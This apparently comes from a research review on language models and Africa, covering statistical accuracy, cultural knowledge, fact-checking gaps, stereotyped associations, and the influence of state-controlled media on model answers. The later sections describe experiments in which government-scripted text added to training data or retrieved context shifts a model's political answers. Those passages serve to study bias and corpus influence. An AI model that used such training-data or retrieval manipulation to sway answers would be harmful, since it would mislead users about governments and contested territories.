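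The results for the 54 countries give little support to the idea that news volume is decisive for accuracy. Claude Opus 5 got 26.0 per cent of the statistics questions right across the continent. Its scores on all questions, including the easy ones on politics and culture, ranged from 28.8 per cent for Chad to 58.4 per cent for Morocco. Chad and the Central African Republic (31.1 per cent) have very little written news, so their low scores fit the idea. But Nigeria scored 36.0 per cent and Burundi 45.6, although Madrid-Morales and colleagues listed 150 news sites in Nigeria and only 17 in Burundi. With about 125 questions per country, chance could produce a gap this size, but Nigeria should have been well ahead if news volume mattered much to these scores.

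Language models also often get figures about small places in rich countries wrong. In *LocalBench*, Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) tested 13 models, and versions with web search, on questions about 526 counties in the United States, drawn from census data, local news and Reddit. They counted a numerical answer as correct only if it was within 2 per cent of the true figure. GPT-4.1 with web search did best on the numerical questions, with 15.5 per cent correct, and no model without search got more than 12.8 per cent.

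Gemini 2.5 Pro with search scored highest on the other questions, at 56.8 per cent. Search raised Gemini's score by 4.3 points but lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0 to 35.6 per cent. Larger models did not reliably score higher, since the largest Qwen model did no better than much smaller ones.

These scores are not directly comparable with the Nigerian ones, because the tolerance, models and questions all differ. But they show that a model can fail on local figures even in the country with the most text online. Part of the deficit on African statistics is therefore probably a general weakness with numbers that few people write about. That weakness cannot explain the whole deficit, because the questions about Nigeria and the UK both concerned national figures and the gap was still about 30 points.

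### Everyday culture

Studies of everyday culture appear to show the opposite about language. For *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026), native speakers of 15 African languages wrote roughly 7,500 questions and answers about pictures from their own countries, in their language and in English. The researchers tested models on these questions and on two text-only tests that require little knowledge of Africa: whether one sentence follows from another, and general knowledge. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models.

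| Model | Sentences: English | Sentences: African languages | General knowledge: English | General knowledge: African languages | Culture: English | Culture: African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 | 76.3 | 94.0 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 3n 4B | 78.3 | 51.2 | 62.2 | 37.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 |
| Qwen 2.5-Omni 7B | 81.1 | 34.3 | 73.8 | 36.1 | 49.8 | 31.3 |

Across five models, switching from English to an African language lowered scores by 13 to 47 points on the sentence test and by 2 to 19 points on the culture questions. Tonja and colleagues treat the drop on the sentence test as the language gap and the drop on the culture questions as the gap in cultural knowledge, and conclude that language is the main limitation. But the culture questions were the same in both languages, so that drop also measures the effect of language. To measure the effect of knowledge,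 they would have needed to ask similar questions about another country's culture.

The results of Afolabi and colleagues agree with the Nigerian ones better than the two conclusions suggest. The culture questions had four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25 per cent, and a rough estimate of the share it can answer without guessing is (score − 25)/75. This share falls from 72 per cent in English to 68 per cent in African languages for Gemini, from 40 to 22 per cent for Gemma, and from 33 to 8 per cent for Qwen. The weaker models lost a large share of their knowledge in an African language and the strongest lost little, much as with the British and American statistics. Afolabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subject, arguing that models largely know African culture and mainly lose accuracy through language. The mix of strong and weak models and the different definitions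 of a knowledge gap may explain as much of the disagreement as the subject does.

Models probably know less about everyday culture than that argument assumes. Without answer options, Gemini got only 38 per cent of the culture questions right in English. Claude Opus 5 scored 96 per cent on culture, but on questions about prominent things such as landmarks, which are far better documented than the objects and customs in people's own photographs. A model may also get a picture question wrong because it does not recognise what is shown, even if its training data included text about it.

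Tonja and colleagues also had speakers read the questions aloud. Gemini did about as well with speech as with text, but the smaller models answered almost none of the spoken questions in African languages correctly without multiple-choice options. The Qwen models identified the language correctly only 2 to 4 per cent of the time, no better than guessing among 15 languages. Smaller models like these would be of little use to someone who gets the news by radio and asks questions by voice.

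### Checking claims from different regions

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can tell true news statements from false ones. The 600 statements were from 2017 to 2023, with 100 from each of six regions. Half were true and came from prominent news outlets in the region, and half were false and came from AFP's fact-checking service. Three models labelled each statement "true", "false" or "unclear", first from memory and then with access to Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

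| Region | GPT-4o, memory | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, memory | Llama 3.3, memory | GPT-4o, Wikipedia | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Wikipedia | Llama 3.3, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 43 | 66 | 67 | 19 | 24 | 58 |
| Latin America | 60 | 82 | 83 | 25 | 40 | 82 |
| Middle East | 63 | 85 | 76 | 26 | 38 | 76 |
| Asia-Pacific | 73 | 87 | 84 | 42 | 46 | 85 |
| Europe | 76 | 92 | 87 | 33 | 69 | 87 |
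| North America | 75 | 97 | 96 | 52 | 74 | 93 |

All three models did worst on African statements, both with and without Wikipedia. Scores were also lower for Latin American statements than for North American ones, but the gap was smaller. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better on all regions.

Access to Wikipedia lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy from 65.0 to 32.8 per cent, which Coelho and colleagues describe as worse than random guessing. But they counted "unclear" as wrong, and GPT-4o gave that label to 396 of the 600 statements, up from 184 without Wikipedia. The number it labelled true when false, or false when true, fell from 26 to 7. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also answered "unclear" much more often with Wikipedia, and its true-or-false mistakes fell from 42 to 24. The paper does not separate these mistakes from "unclear" labels by region, so Africa's low scores may reflect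 more mistakes, more "unclear" labels or both.

In a third version of the test, the researchers gave the models the article that each statement came from. Accuracy rose to between 97 and 100 per cent in every region, and was 98 or 99 per cent for Africa. The task was easy because the article for each false statement was the fact-check itself. Still, the regional gap almost disappeared, so the models had no particular trouble reading reports about Africa. A real fact-checking system would have to find the article first, and there might not be one for a claim that only a local radio station had examined.

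## Stereotyped descriptions of places and people

Stereotyped descriptions, such as those that present the Central African Republic only in terms of its armed groups, depend on what a model associates with a place. Researchers have shown that models learn such associations from text, but they have not shown how much of that text is news.

### How selective reporting becomes an association

Suppose 1,000 newsworthy things happen in a country in a year, and 50 of them involve armed conflict. Foreign editors report 40 of those 50, but only 60 of the other 950. Conflict then accounts for 5 per cent of the events and 40 per cent of the articles. If 10 per cent of all articles in a corpus mention conflict, the country and conflict appear together four times as often as they would by chance. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) expresses this ratio as a logarithm:

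PMI = log₂ [P(country and conflict) / (P(country) × P(conflict))] = log₂ (0.40 / 0.10) = 2

A PMI of zero means no association, and each additional point doubles the ratio. The measure does not show whether the reporting is fair, because a country where 40 per cent of events involved conflict would have the same PMI if editors reported every event. It also does not reflect the amount of text. A count of 40 articles out of 100 gives the same value as 40,000 out of 100,000, although a model learns far more from the larger set.

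A PMI of 2 also does not mean that 40 per cent of a model's answers about the country will mention conflict. That share depends partly on the question, since a request for a recipe makes words about fighting unlikely whatever the country. It also depends on how the system picks its words. Many systems have a temperature setting, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model has learned to begin a description of the country with conflict 40 per cent of the time, politics 25, the economy 20 and sport 15. It begins with conflict in 40 per cent of answers at a temperature of 1, in 56 per cent at 0.5, and almost every time close to zero. The answers can therefore be more one-sided than the articles, even though the model has learned the proportions correctly. Post-training can also make the answers more or less one-sided.

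### The dispute over Africa's media image

Critics have long accused Western media of covering Africa mainly through wars, famines and epidemics, and of treating its 54 countries as one place. Africa No Filter used its survey to make the same criticism of African outlets. But 13 per cent of their stories dealt with political violence, unrest or armed conflict, far less than the 40 per cent in the example above.

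Two media scholars have questioned the evidence that Western media stereotype Africa. Martin Scott (2017), in *The Myth of Representations of Africa*, reviewed research on British and American media and found that it concentrated on too few countries, events and newspapers to support claims about the whole continent. Toussaint Nothias (2018), in *How Western Journalists Actually Write About Africa*, checked several specific criticisms against newspaper articles and found less support for them than critics had assumed. Neither study shows that coverage is balanced.

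Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. A war can take up most of the foreign coverage of a country and still receive few articles for its size, as the war in Somalia does by Nemkova's attention ratio. The complaints that news from Somalia is all about war and that the war gets too little coverage can therefore both be right.

### Tracing associations to the training text

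Open models let researchers look for the text behind an association. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, did this with OLMo-7B and its training corpus, Dolma. They had the model complete sentences such as "My neighbor is Malaysian. At dinner, he probably likes to eat" 300 times for each of 110 cultures, and did the same for clothing. They then searched Dolma for documents that mentioned the food or garment near the culture and were mainly about that culture. They counted an association as memorised if such documents made up an unusually large share of all those mentioning the item.

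By this test, the model had memorised 46 per cent of the food items and 26 per cent of the clothing items. Cultures that appeared often in Dolma had more memorised items, and some rare ones had none. For rare cultures, the model tended to produce generic items, such as chicken or a T-shirt, or to borrow from a better-known culture, such as by putting Koreans in kimonos. A shallow description of a people can therefore come from too little text about them, even without hostile text. Li, Goel and colleagues searched all of Dolma and did not separate news from other documents.

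Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage*, found that a model's associations with a place can also override what an image shows. They gave 27 current models satellite and aerial images from 43 disasters and asked whether any buildings were damaged. Some images were taken before the disaster, when every building was intact. The models wrongly reported damage in 7.4 per cent of these intact scenes when the question named no place, and in 12.6 per cent when it named the place without mentioning a disaster. The figure fell to 2.5 per cent when the question named a place with no well-known disaster, such as Marseille.

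Place names also affected how often the models detected real damage. They detected it in 68.5 per cent of damaged scenes when given no name, 72.7 per cent when given the name of the place where the disaster happened, and 54.5 per cent when given the name of a place not associated with disasters. A model may therefore overlook destruction in places little known for disasters. The name of a town like Bambari, which is little known for disasters but associated with civil war, could raise or lower detection.

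The link to training text is better supported here than in most studies of stereotypes. Chen and colleagues used text alone to test what ten open models knew about each disaster. Naming the place and date had a larger effect for better-known disasters (a rank correlation of 0.55). In two OLMo-2 models, whose training text is public, knowledge of a disaster rose with how often it appeared in the corpus (0.57 and 0.59). For recent disasters that the open models did not recognise, naming the place and date caused no extra false alarms. But the researchers did not change what any model knew, so a third factor could explain part of the pattern.

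They also counted phrases such as "war in Nigeria", "Nigeria conflict" and "fighting in Nigeria" in Dolma. Set beside recorded deaths from organised violence between 1989 and 2024, the counts differ enormously:

| Country | Deaths | Conflict phrases in Dolma | Phrases per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 127,241 | 1,984,053 | 15.6 |
| Ukraine | 245,068 | 1,218,636 | 5.0 |
| Libya | 14,003 | 61,003 | 4.4 |
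| Yemen | 62,779 | 187,515 | 3.0 |
| Syria | 413,311 | 389,904 | 0.9 |
| Somalia | 64,575 | 21,210 | 0.3 |
| Nigeria | 73,822 | 10,826 | 0.15 |

Ukraine has about 34 times as many phrases per death as Nigeria. The list of phrases exaggerates the gap, because journalists usually call Nigeria's violence an insurgency or banditry, while "Iraq war" appears in many articles about American politics. Libya's high figure shows that the gap is not simply between Africa and the rest of the world. Even so, the counts suggest that the web is not full of text about Nigerian wars. Conflict could still make up a large share of the foreign text about Nigeria, but checking that would require the total number of documents about the country, which the study does not give.

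Models seem to associate war with the countries whose wars are most written about. Chen and colleagues showed models 204 images of undamaged residential areas in 34 countries, without naming any place, and separately asked where each image was taken. When open models wrongly placed a peaceful country's image in a country with a recent major conflict, they chose Ukraine 58 per cent of the time. They reported damage in 19.3 per cent of these misplaced images, and in 6.9 per cent of the other images from peaceful countries.

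False reports of damage were more strongly associated with the landscape than with the guessed country. The odds of such a report were almost four times as high for arid places. In a separate check, the models reported damage in 45.7 per cent of responses for Khartoum, and recolouring the Khartoum images to match Rotterdam's made almost no difference. The models may have associated the city's building patterns with war, or they may have found dusty, low-rise districts hard to interpret.

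### Ratings and forced choices

Most audits of how models judge places ask the models to rate places or choose between them. In an early example, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) gave five models from 2023 the coordinates, address and surroundings of locations around the world and asked them to rate the residents from 0.0 to 9.9 for likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic. They considered a model unbiased if it gave every location the same rating, answered at random or refused. Ratings tended to be higher where more infants survive, their proxy for good living conditions. The rank correlation reached 0.70 for GPT-3.5 Turbo's intelligence ratings. Much of Africa, the Middle East and South Asia ranked low.

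The morality ratings that GPT-4 Turbo printed had a correlation of only 0.10 with living conditions. The correlation was 0.55 when Manvi and colleagues instead calculated average ratings from the probabilities the model gave to each possible first digit. For example, a model might rate people in Oslo 7 with a probability of 90 per cent and 6 with a probability of 10 per cent, while the probabilities for people in Niamey are 80 and 20 per cent. It would print a 7 for both cities, but the averages would be 6.9 and 6.8. Post-training may have made the printed ratings more alike without removing the underlying ranking, although nobody compared the model before and after post-training.

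A rank correlation also says nothing about the size of the differences. It would be just as high if every gap were a thousandth of a point, and some of GPT-4 Turbo's gaps were nearly that small. To account for this, the researchers calculated a bias score:

bias = (rank correlation) × (average distance of ratings from their mean) × (share of questions answered)²

GPT-4 Turbo averaged 0.10 on this score and Gemini Pro averaged 0.54, so the choice of model made a large difference even in 2023. The headline correlation of 0.70 does not show this difference.

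Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute and the University of Kentucky, conducted the largest audit, *The silicon gaze*. Between March and May 2025, they sent 20.3 million questions to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 311 comparisons between countries, on subjects from bread to intelligence, such as "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" For each comparison, they asked about every pair of 197 countries in both orders, a total of 38,612 questions. A country gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model chose the other country both times, and scored zero if the answers differed. The remaining questions compared states, cities and neighbourhoods in the United States, Brazil and Britain.

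For "Where is smarter", every high-income country was in the top group. All African countries except Tunisia and South Africa were in the middle or lower groups, and Chad came last. Sub-Saharan Africa also ranked low for bread. But Nigeria ranked high for music, and Egypt, Nigeria and Ethiopia ranked above their neighbours on "Where are people more artsy", so the model's associations with the continent were evidently not all negative.

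The instructions said "You have to pick one", so a model that would normally list several considerations had to name a winner. When the researchers asked a similar question in ChatGPT's ordinary interface, about the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, though its examples were all high-income countries. The audit also used a temperature of 0.1, which turns a slight preference into a near-certain choice. If the model would choose Germany over another country 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, and it chooses Germany 98 per cent of the time. The rankings therefore show which country the model prefers but can greatly exaggerate the strength of that preference.

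About 16 per cent of the country comparisons ended in a tie or a refusal. These were most common for insulting questions about stupidity, ugliness or laziness, and least common for safety, corruption and political stability. Kerche and colleagues suspect that post-training discouraged the model from judging individuals but not societies. This is plausible, but their count combines refusals with inconsistent answers, and the model sometimes chose whichever country came first, so some of the apparent caution may only be an effect of the order.

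Kerche and colleagues explain the rankings with five kinds of bias. Availability bias comes from a lack of accessible text, and pattern bias from words that often appear together. Averaging bias flattens many sources into one common view, trope bias repeats familiar clichés, and proxy bias replaces a vague quality with something countable, such as Michelin stars. The categories are useful for describing results but hard to test. A shortage of text explains why many African countries rank low for art, but it also explains how a few famous musicians could lift Nigeria's ranking for music, so it cannot predict whether a country will rank high or low. Kerche and colleagues call their discussion interpretive, and they did not compare the rankings with word counts or any other statistics.

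A different question can reverse the result. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) had models act as gatekeepers, choosing between a requester from the Global South and one from the Global North. GPT, Gemini and Claude chose Southern countries more often the poorer they were, with rank correlations between selection and income of −0.79, −0.73 and −0.69. Two small open models, Gemma and Llama, chose the Southern requester only 11 to 13 per cent of the time even when incomes were equal. A model can apparently rank poor countries low for intelligence and still favour them when it allocates something. Neither result shows the model's general attitude to Africa or what it would write in an ordinary answer.

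### What models write when they are free to choose

Open-ended answers are harder to score than forced choices, and the simplest measures, such as length and sentence type, do not capture how a place is framed. Wijewickrema (2026), in *Myth, reality, or in between*, gave ChatGPT prompts about 98 countries and sorted the sentences in its answers into opinions, facts and neutral directives. The answers were of similar length for every region. The type of sentence depended on whether the prompt asked for a description or for figures, but not on the country. In an accompanying survey, most users had noticed no geographical bias, though some in East Asia and South America had concerns.

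Two answers can have the same length and mix of facts and opinions even if one describes museums and the other massacres. Users also can't easily notice a skewed choice of topics, because they see only a few answers and the skew appears only across many. Wijewickrema's results are therefore evidence against open insults and conspicuously short answers, but they provide little evidence about framing. Kerche and colleagues cite a study by Georgiou (2025) that did find a difference in the sentiment of generated text between the Global North and South.

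*From Charts to Fair Narratives* (2025) tested models on the same 100 charts, attributed to different countries, 20 in each income group. The models tended to interpret a chart more favourably when it supposedly came from a rich country. The average gap was widest between Switzerland and South Sudan. Since the data were identical, the country's name must have caused the difference, though some models were much less affected than others.

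*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of free writing by recent models. The researchers asked 23 models for stories of about 200 words in ten languages. Each prompt specified a situation, such as a job interview, and one characteristic of the main character, such as a religion or an income level. Other models then recorded which further characteristics each story gave the character. From about 650,000 stories, the researchers kept associations that were statistically significant and at least twice as common as expected. The ratio of observed to expected frequency, called lift, would be 4 in the conflict example.

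The study found 1,580 associations, many of them harmless, such as agriculture with rural life. A panel of 247 people in Britain judged which were harmful. Each model produced 20 to 45 harmful associations, and a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger and more capable models did no better. Some of these models have almost perfect scores on BBQ, an older multiple-choice test of social bias, so they can recognise a stereotype in a question and still reproduce it in their stories. The stereotype can lie in the pattern across stories even when no single story is offensive. For example, a model can write kindly about each poor character and still give poor characters the same few lives.

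*StereoTales* is good evidence that post-training can remove overt prejudice but leave a skewed choice of details, though it covers types of people, not African countries. Its most relevant finding is a link between living in the countryside and being illiterate, which appeared almost only in languages that the researchers associate with developing countries. No one appears to have collected thousands of free-form descriptions of African countries from current models and counted how often they mention war, poverty, business or music. The claim that today's models describe Africa mainly through crises is therefore still an inference.

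### Stereotypes that Africans hold about one another

Some of the stereotypes in models' answers concern groups within African countries, and tests written in the United States are likely to miss them. Interviewers for *SAFARI* (Verma, Ammah and colleagues, 2026) telephoned 410 people in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa and asked, in each person's preferred language, for common stereotypes in their country. They collected 3,534 stereotypes, many of which linked the Ewe in Ghana or the Kamba in Kenya with witchcraft, or the Kikuyu in Kenya and the Igbo in Nigeria with money.

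The researchers then tested whether models would draw conclusions from these stereotypes. For example, a model might be given "A wealthy person opened a shop" and have to decide whether "A Kikuyu person opened a shop" follows. It does not, so a model that answers yes has endorsed the stereotype that Kikuyu people are wealthy. The table shows the percentage of tests in which the three newest models endorsed a stereotype.

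| Country and language | GPT-5.1: English | GPT-5.1: local | Gemini 3 Pro: English | Gemini 3 Pro: local | Claude Opus 4.5: English | Claude Opus 4.5: local |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya (Swahili) | 22.0 | 17.0 | 36.2 | 38.8 | 28.5 | 26.9 |
| Ghana (Akan) | 9.3 | 19.5 | 21.4 | 34.4 | 14.1 | 29.5 |
| Nigeria (Hausa) | 7.8 | 16.8 | 18.7 | 30.7 | 15.8 | 30.2 |
| South Africa (Zulu) | 4.5 | 4.2 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 12.1 | 17.8 |

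Across all six models that Verma and colleagues tested, the rate of stereotyping was higher in the local language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, including every one for Akan and Hausa. Yet they write that stereotyping is higher in English in many cases, and suggest that models often fail to produce meaningful text in the local languages. Poor command of a language could itself raise the rate, because a model that misreads the sentences may wrongly accept any conclusion. Testing the models on similar sentences without stereotypes would show how often that happens.

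*AfriStereo* (2025) collected another 1,163 stereotypes in Senegal, Kenya and Nigeria and found significant bias in models released between 2019 and 2024. Better local coverage may not cure stereotyping, because people in Accra and Nairobi supplied associations for these collections, and some of the same associations presumably appear in local newspapers and online comments. More Ghanaian text could teach a model a great deal about the Ewe but also expose it to more of their neighbours' stereotypes about them.

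### Separating news from other sources

News is only one possible source of these associations. A Wikipedia article on a country usually covers its wars, aid agencies describe the hunger and displacement they work to relieve, and travel writers favour beaches and wildlife. Kerche and colleagues attribute Costa Rica's first place for "better vibes" largely to travel writing and social media, which repeat the national slogan "pura vida". The sources also draw on one another, since journalists quote aid agencies and Wikipedia editors cite journalists.

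None of these studies isolates the effect of news. Chen and colleagues come closest, because they compared several measures of a disaster's prominence. The effect of naming a place and date had a rank correlation of 0.33 with an index based on Wikipedia (page views, article length and number of language editions) and 0.24 with mentions in web text. With only 43 disasters, chance could easily explain a difference that small. Web text also includes news, aid reports and blogs, so even a clear difference would not have shown which of these sources mattered.

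Researchers could learn more by studying countries whose descriptions vary by source. They could measure how often news, Wikipedia, travel writing and aid reports mention conflict in each country, then ask an open model for several hundred descriptions of each one. If a country's news is mostly about fighting and its travel writing mostly about the coast, the topics in the model's descriptions would indicate which source they resemble more closely. To show that the news caused the resemblance, researchers would still have to train a model without news.

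## State-controlled news and model answers about governments

A government can influence what language models write about it without contacting the companies that build them. State-controlled media, whose editorial line a government directs, usually let anyone read their articles for free. Independent newspapers in the same country may charge readers, block crawlers or close. Suppose a web corpus contains 400 pages in one language about a country's government, with 100 from the state news agency and 300 from independent newspapers. If two thirds of the independent pages disappear, the agency's share doubles from 25 to 50 per cent, even though it has published nothing new. A model trained on the remaining pages will be more likely to describe the government as the agency does.

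Censorship adds to the effect by keeping critical articles off the web. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) gives this as one reason for filtering Russian-language pages more strictly than others. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, suggest that an institution influences models most when it produces much of the text on a subject and repeats the same phrases. They also expect more influence in a language that has little other text online and few speakers abroad.

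### How much state text the corpora contain

To build their dataset WorldStateMedia, Li and colleagues found the websites of 640 state and public media organisations and extracted every page from those sites in the two FineWeb collections. This produced 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages. They classed each outlet as controlled (such as Russia's RT) or independent (such as the BBC).

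The share of English pages from state and public media that came from controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025, mainly because pages from independent broadcasters nearly disappeared. State and public media together supplied only 0.36 per cent of all English pages in 2013 and 0.19 per cent in 2025. These figures imply that controlled outlets went from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Controlled outlets more than doubled their pages in 2016, and many independent broadcasters began to refuse crawlers in 2024.

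Li and colleagues slightly overstate the rise because they applied each outlet's 2025 label to every earlier year, and the US agency that runs Voice of America received the label "controlled" only in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

State media make up a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages than in Chinese. They supplied 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur pages, 8.3 per cent of Turkmen pages and 7.8 per cent of Belarusian pages, mostly from controlled outlets. They supplied only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages, because there is so much other text in Chinese.

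Counting websites misses state text that other sites copy, so Waight and colleagues searched for the text itself. They compared 189 million Chinese pages in CulturaX, a corpus derived from Common Crawl, with 530,694 Chinese newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches President Xi Jinping's ideas. A page counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with these articles to suggest copying. About 3.1 million pages (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent.

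Only 12 per cent of the matching pages were on known government or news sites. This may explain why the estimate is about eight times the 0.2 per cent that Li and colleagues got by counting websites, although the two corpora also differ. Most matching pages repeated only some passages from a state article.

Waight and colleagues then looked for signs that commercial models, whose training data are secret, had trained on the same text. They chose 1,000 20-word phrases typical of state text and gave the first ten words of each to five OpenAI and Anthropic models. Depending on the model, 3 to almost 10 per cent of the completions nearly matched the original. The rate was at least as high as for phrases common elsewhere on the Chinese web. The models had therefore very probably trained on state text, though perhaps through copies on blogs or forums. Both this test and the corpus search are observational,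 and neither shows that state text affects a model's opinions.

### Experiments with training and retrieval

To test for an effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on very little Chinese text, with up to 64,000 Chinese documents. They trained one version on government-scripted articles, another on unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar subjects, and a third on ordinary web pages. GPT-4o then compared each version's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of the original model.

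After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Training on the other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, but by less. The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing systems, such as Japanese.

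This is good evidence that state text can cause more favourable answers, because the researchers controlled what each version was trained on. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect in a commercial model, because the scripted articles came near the end of this model's training and the training data contained little other Chinese text to offset them. The 80 per cent figure also measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, so it would be 100 per cent if every answer became only very slightly more favourable.

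State media can also affect answers through retrieval, without any training. Li and colleagues asked four models 720 questions about which country owns each of 251 disputed territories, in the languages of the countries that claim them. In one version of the test, a question in Russian came with articles from Russian state outlets only. In another, every question came with articles from the state media of all the countries involved. They measured geopolitical bias as

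bias = (C − O) / O

where C is the share of answers that agree with Wikipedia in the language of the country controlling the territory, and O is the share in the other claimants' languages. If the shares are 80 and 40 per cent, the bias is 100 per cent.

For Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, the bias exceeded 100 per cent when the models received only one country's English-language state articles. State articles in the country's own language had a smaller effect. Li and colleagues suggest that models are more easily swayed in English, or that governments write more partisan articles for foreign readers. Russian outlets, for example, write in English that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while Ukrainian ones write that Russia annexed it.

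Retrieving state media reduced the English answers' agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 tests and increased it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia articles increased it in 7 of 8 tests, but this comparison favours Wikipedia because the correct answers also came from there. When the models received articles from all the claimants, their answers were more consistent across languages but agreed least with Wikipedia.

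This experiment also shows cause and effect, since only the retrieved articles changed. A search engine would rarely return articles from just one government, except perhaps in a language where that government publishes most of the news. The experiment does not measure how often AI search cites state outlets in practice.

### The same question in two languages

Waight and colleagues could not change the training data of commercial models, so they compared answers in different languages. If Chinese state text mainly affects answers in Chinese, a question about China should get a more favourable answer in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, translated into the same language to hide which language each was originally in. For 70 questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time.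 For 191 questions about other subjects, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance.

With a language model as the judge, the figure for China was 69 per cent for Claude Sonnet, 73 for GPT-3.5, 84 for GPT-4o and 88 for Claude Opus. The larger model from each company showed the wider gap. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern with 952 questions real users had asked about Xi or the Communist Party, 822 to ChatGPT and 130 on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

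These tests vary the language of the question, so they provide only indirect evidence about state media. Chinese text differs from English in many other ways, including its writers' opinions, and ordinary Chinese web pages also made Llama's answers more favourable. A developer's choices can also affect the answers. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions.

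To see whether the pattern extends beyond China, Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that each have at least 70 per cent of the world's speakers of their official language. They asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries' governments and leaders, both in the country's language and in English. The less free a country's press was in the Reporters Without Borders index, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so.

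The result held with other measures of media freedom and when the researchers replaced English with Spanish or Chinese, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but Waight and colleagues report that the newest models at the time of publication gave similar results in this test, the memorisation test and the comparison of Chinese with English.

The 37-country comparison is correlational. It uses thousands of questions but covers only 37 countries, ten of them in the two least free categories. Countries such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam differ from Norway in much more than press freedom, including how much text exists online in their languages. The differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, perhaps because models avoid judging politicians. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that no single study is decisive but argue that state media control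 best explains the results of all six together. Their argument is convincing for China, where they found the text in a corpus, traced it in commercial models and reproduced the effect, but for the 37 other countries they have only a correlation between press freedom and model answers.

### How models rate press freedom

Loaiza, Vestrelli and colleagues (2025), in *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom*, asked six models the 117 questions in the Reporters Without Borders survey about each of 180 countries. They converted the answers into scores out of 100 and compared them with the organisation's own. All six models rated most countries as less free than the organisation did, and the share ranged from 71 per cent of countries for DeepSeek to 97 per cent for ChatGPT.

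The gap grew by about a quarter of a point for each extra point of press freedom, so the models underrated a country with a score of 80 by about ten points more than one with a score of 40. Loaiza and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that models underrate free countries more because journalists there publish more criticism of their own governments and media, while authoritarian governments suppress such criticism.

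The widening gap could also arise without any such effect. If a model's score is M = a + bR, where R is the experts' score, the difference is M − R = a + (b − 1)R, which falls as R rises whenever b is less than 1. The measured slope of about −0.25 corresponds to a b of 0.75. A model that has little information about a country's press will tend to give it a middling score, and this alone makes b less than 1.

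Suppressing criticism evidently does not make repressive countries look free either. ChatGPT underrated all but about five of the 180 countries, so it must have underrated nearly all the repressive ones. Foreign newspapers and press freedom groups still write about censorship in Eritrea, even if people there cannot. Suppressed criticism may still explain part of the gap between countries, and researchers could check this by counting critical articles about each country in an open corpus.

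Five of the six models also rated their developer's home country more favourably than their other ratings would predict. DeepSeek gave China nearly 20 points more than the experts did. Since none of the six developers is African, no African country could benefit from this home bias.

### Whether the findings apply to Africa

The best evidence comes from a country where the media are controlled but not scarce. It shows what happens when a government adds millions of pages to an already large body of text, and may not apply to countries with little news of any kind. South Africa is the only African country among the 37, and its press is among the freest on the continent. Waight and colleagues tested it in Afrikaans, the first language of a minority. They also left out languages that GPT-4o translated poorly, which tends to exclude languages with very little text, where they expect governments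 to have the most influence.

Many African governments and newspapers publish in English, French or Arabic. A French training corpus mixes articles from Togo's state news agency with text from France, Canada and Senegal, so the Togolese government has much less control over the French text a model is trained on than the Chinese government has over the Chinese text. Togo's outlets could still dominate a narrow subject, such as a Togolese minister's speeches, if nobody else writes about it.

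Another test by Waight and colleagues suggests that sharing a language with other countries does weaken a government's influence. They asked three models when children should receive various vaccines, using the main languages of 59 countries. The most common answers matched the American schedule, regardless of the language. Where a country's schedule differed from the American one, the models were more likely to give the official local answer if most of the language's speakers lived in that country. If the same holds for political text, Rwanda's government may have more influence over answers in Kinyarwanda than Togo's has over answers in French.

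WorldStateMedia shows how much state-media text exists in several African languages. The table also includes Uyghur for comparison, and its last column is the product of the two before it.

| Language | Share of pages from state and public media | Share of those from controlled outlets | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Zulu | 4.5% | 100% | 4.5% |
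| Egyptian Arabic | 4.5% | 98.7% | 4.4% |
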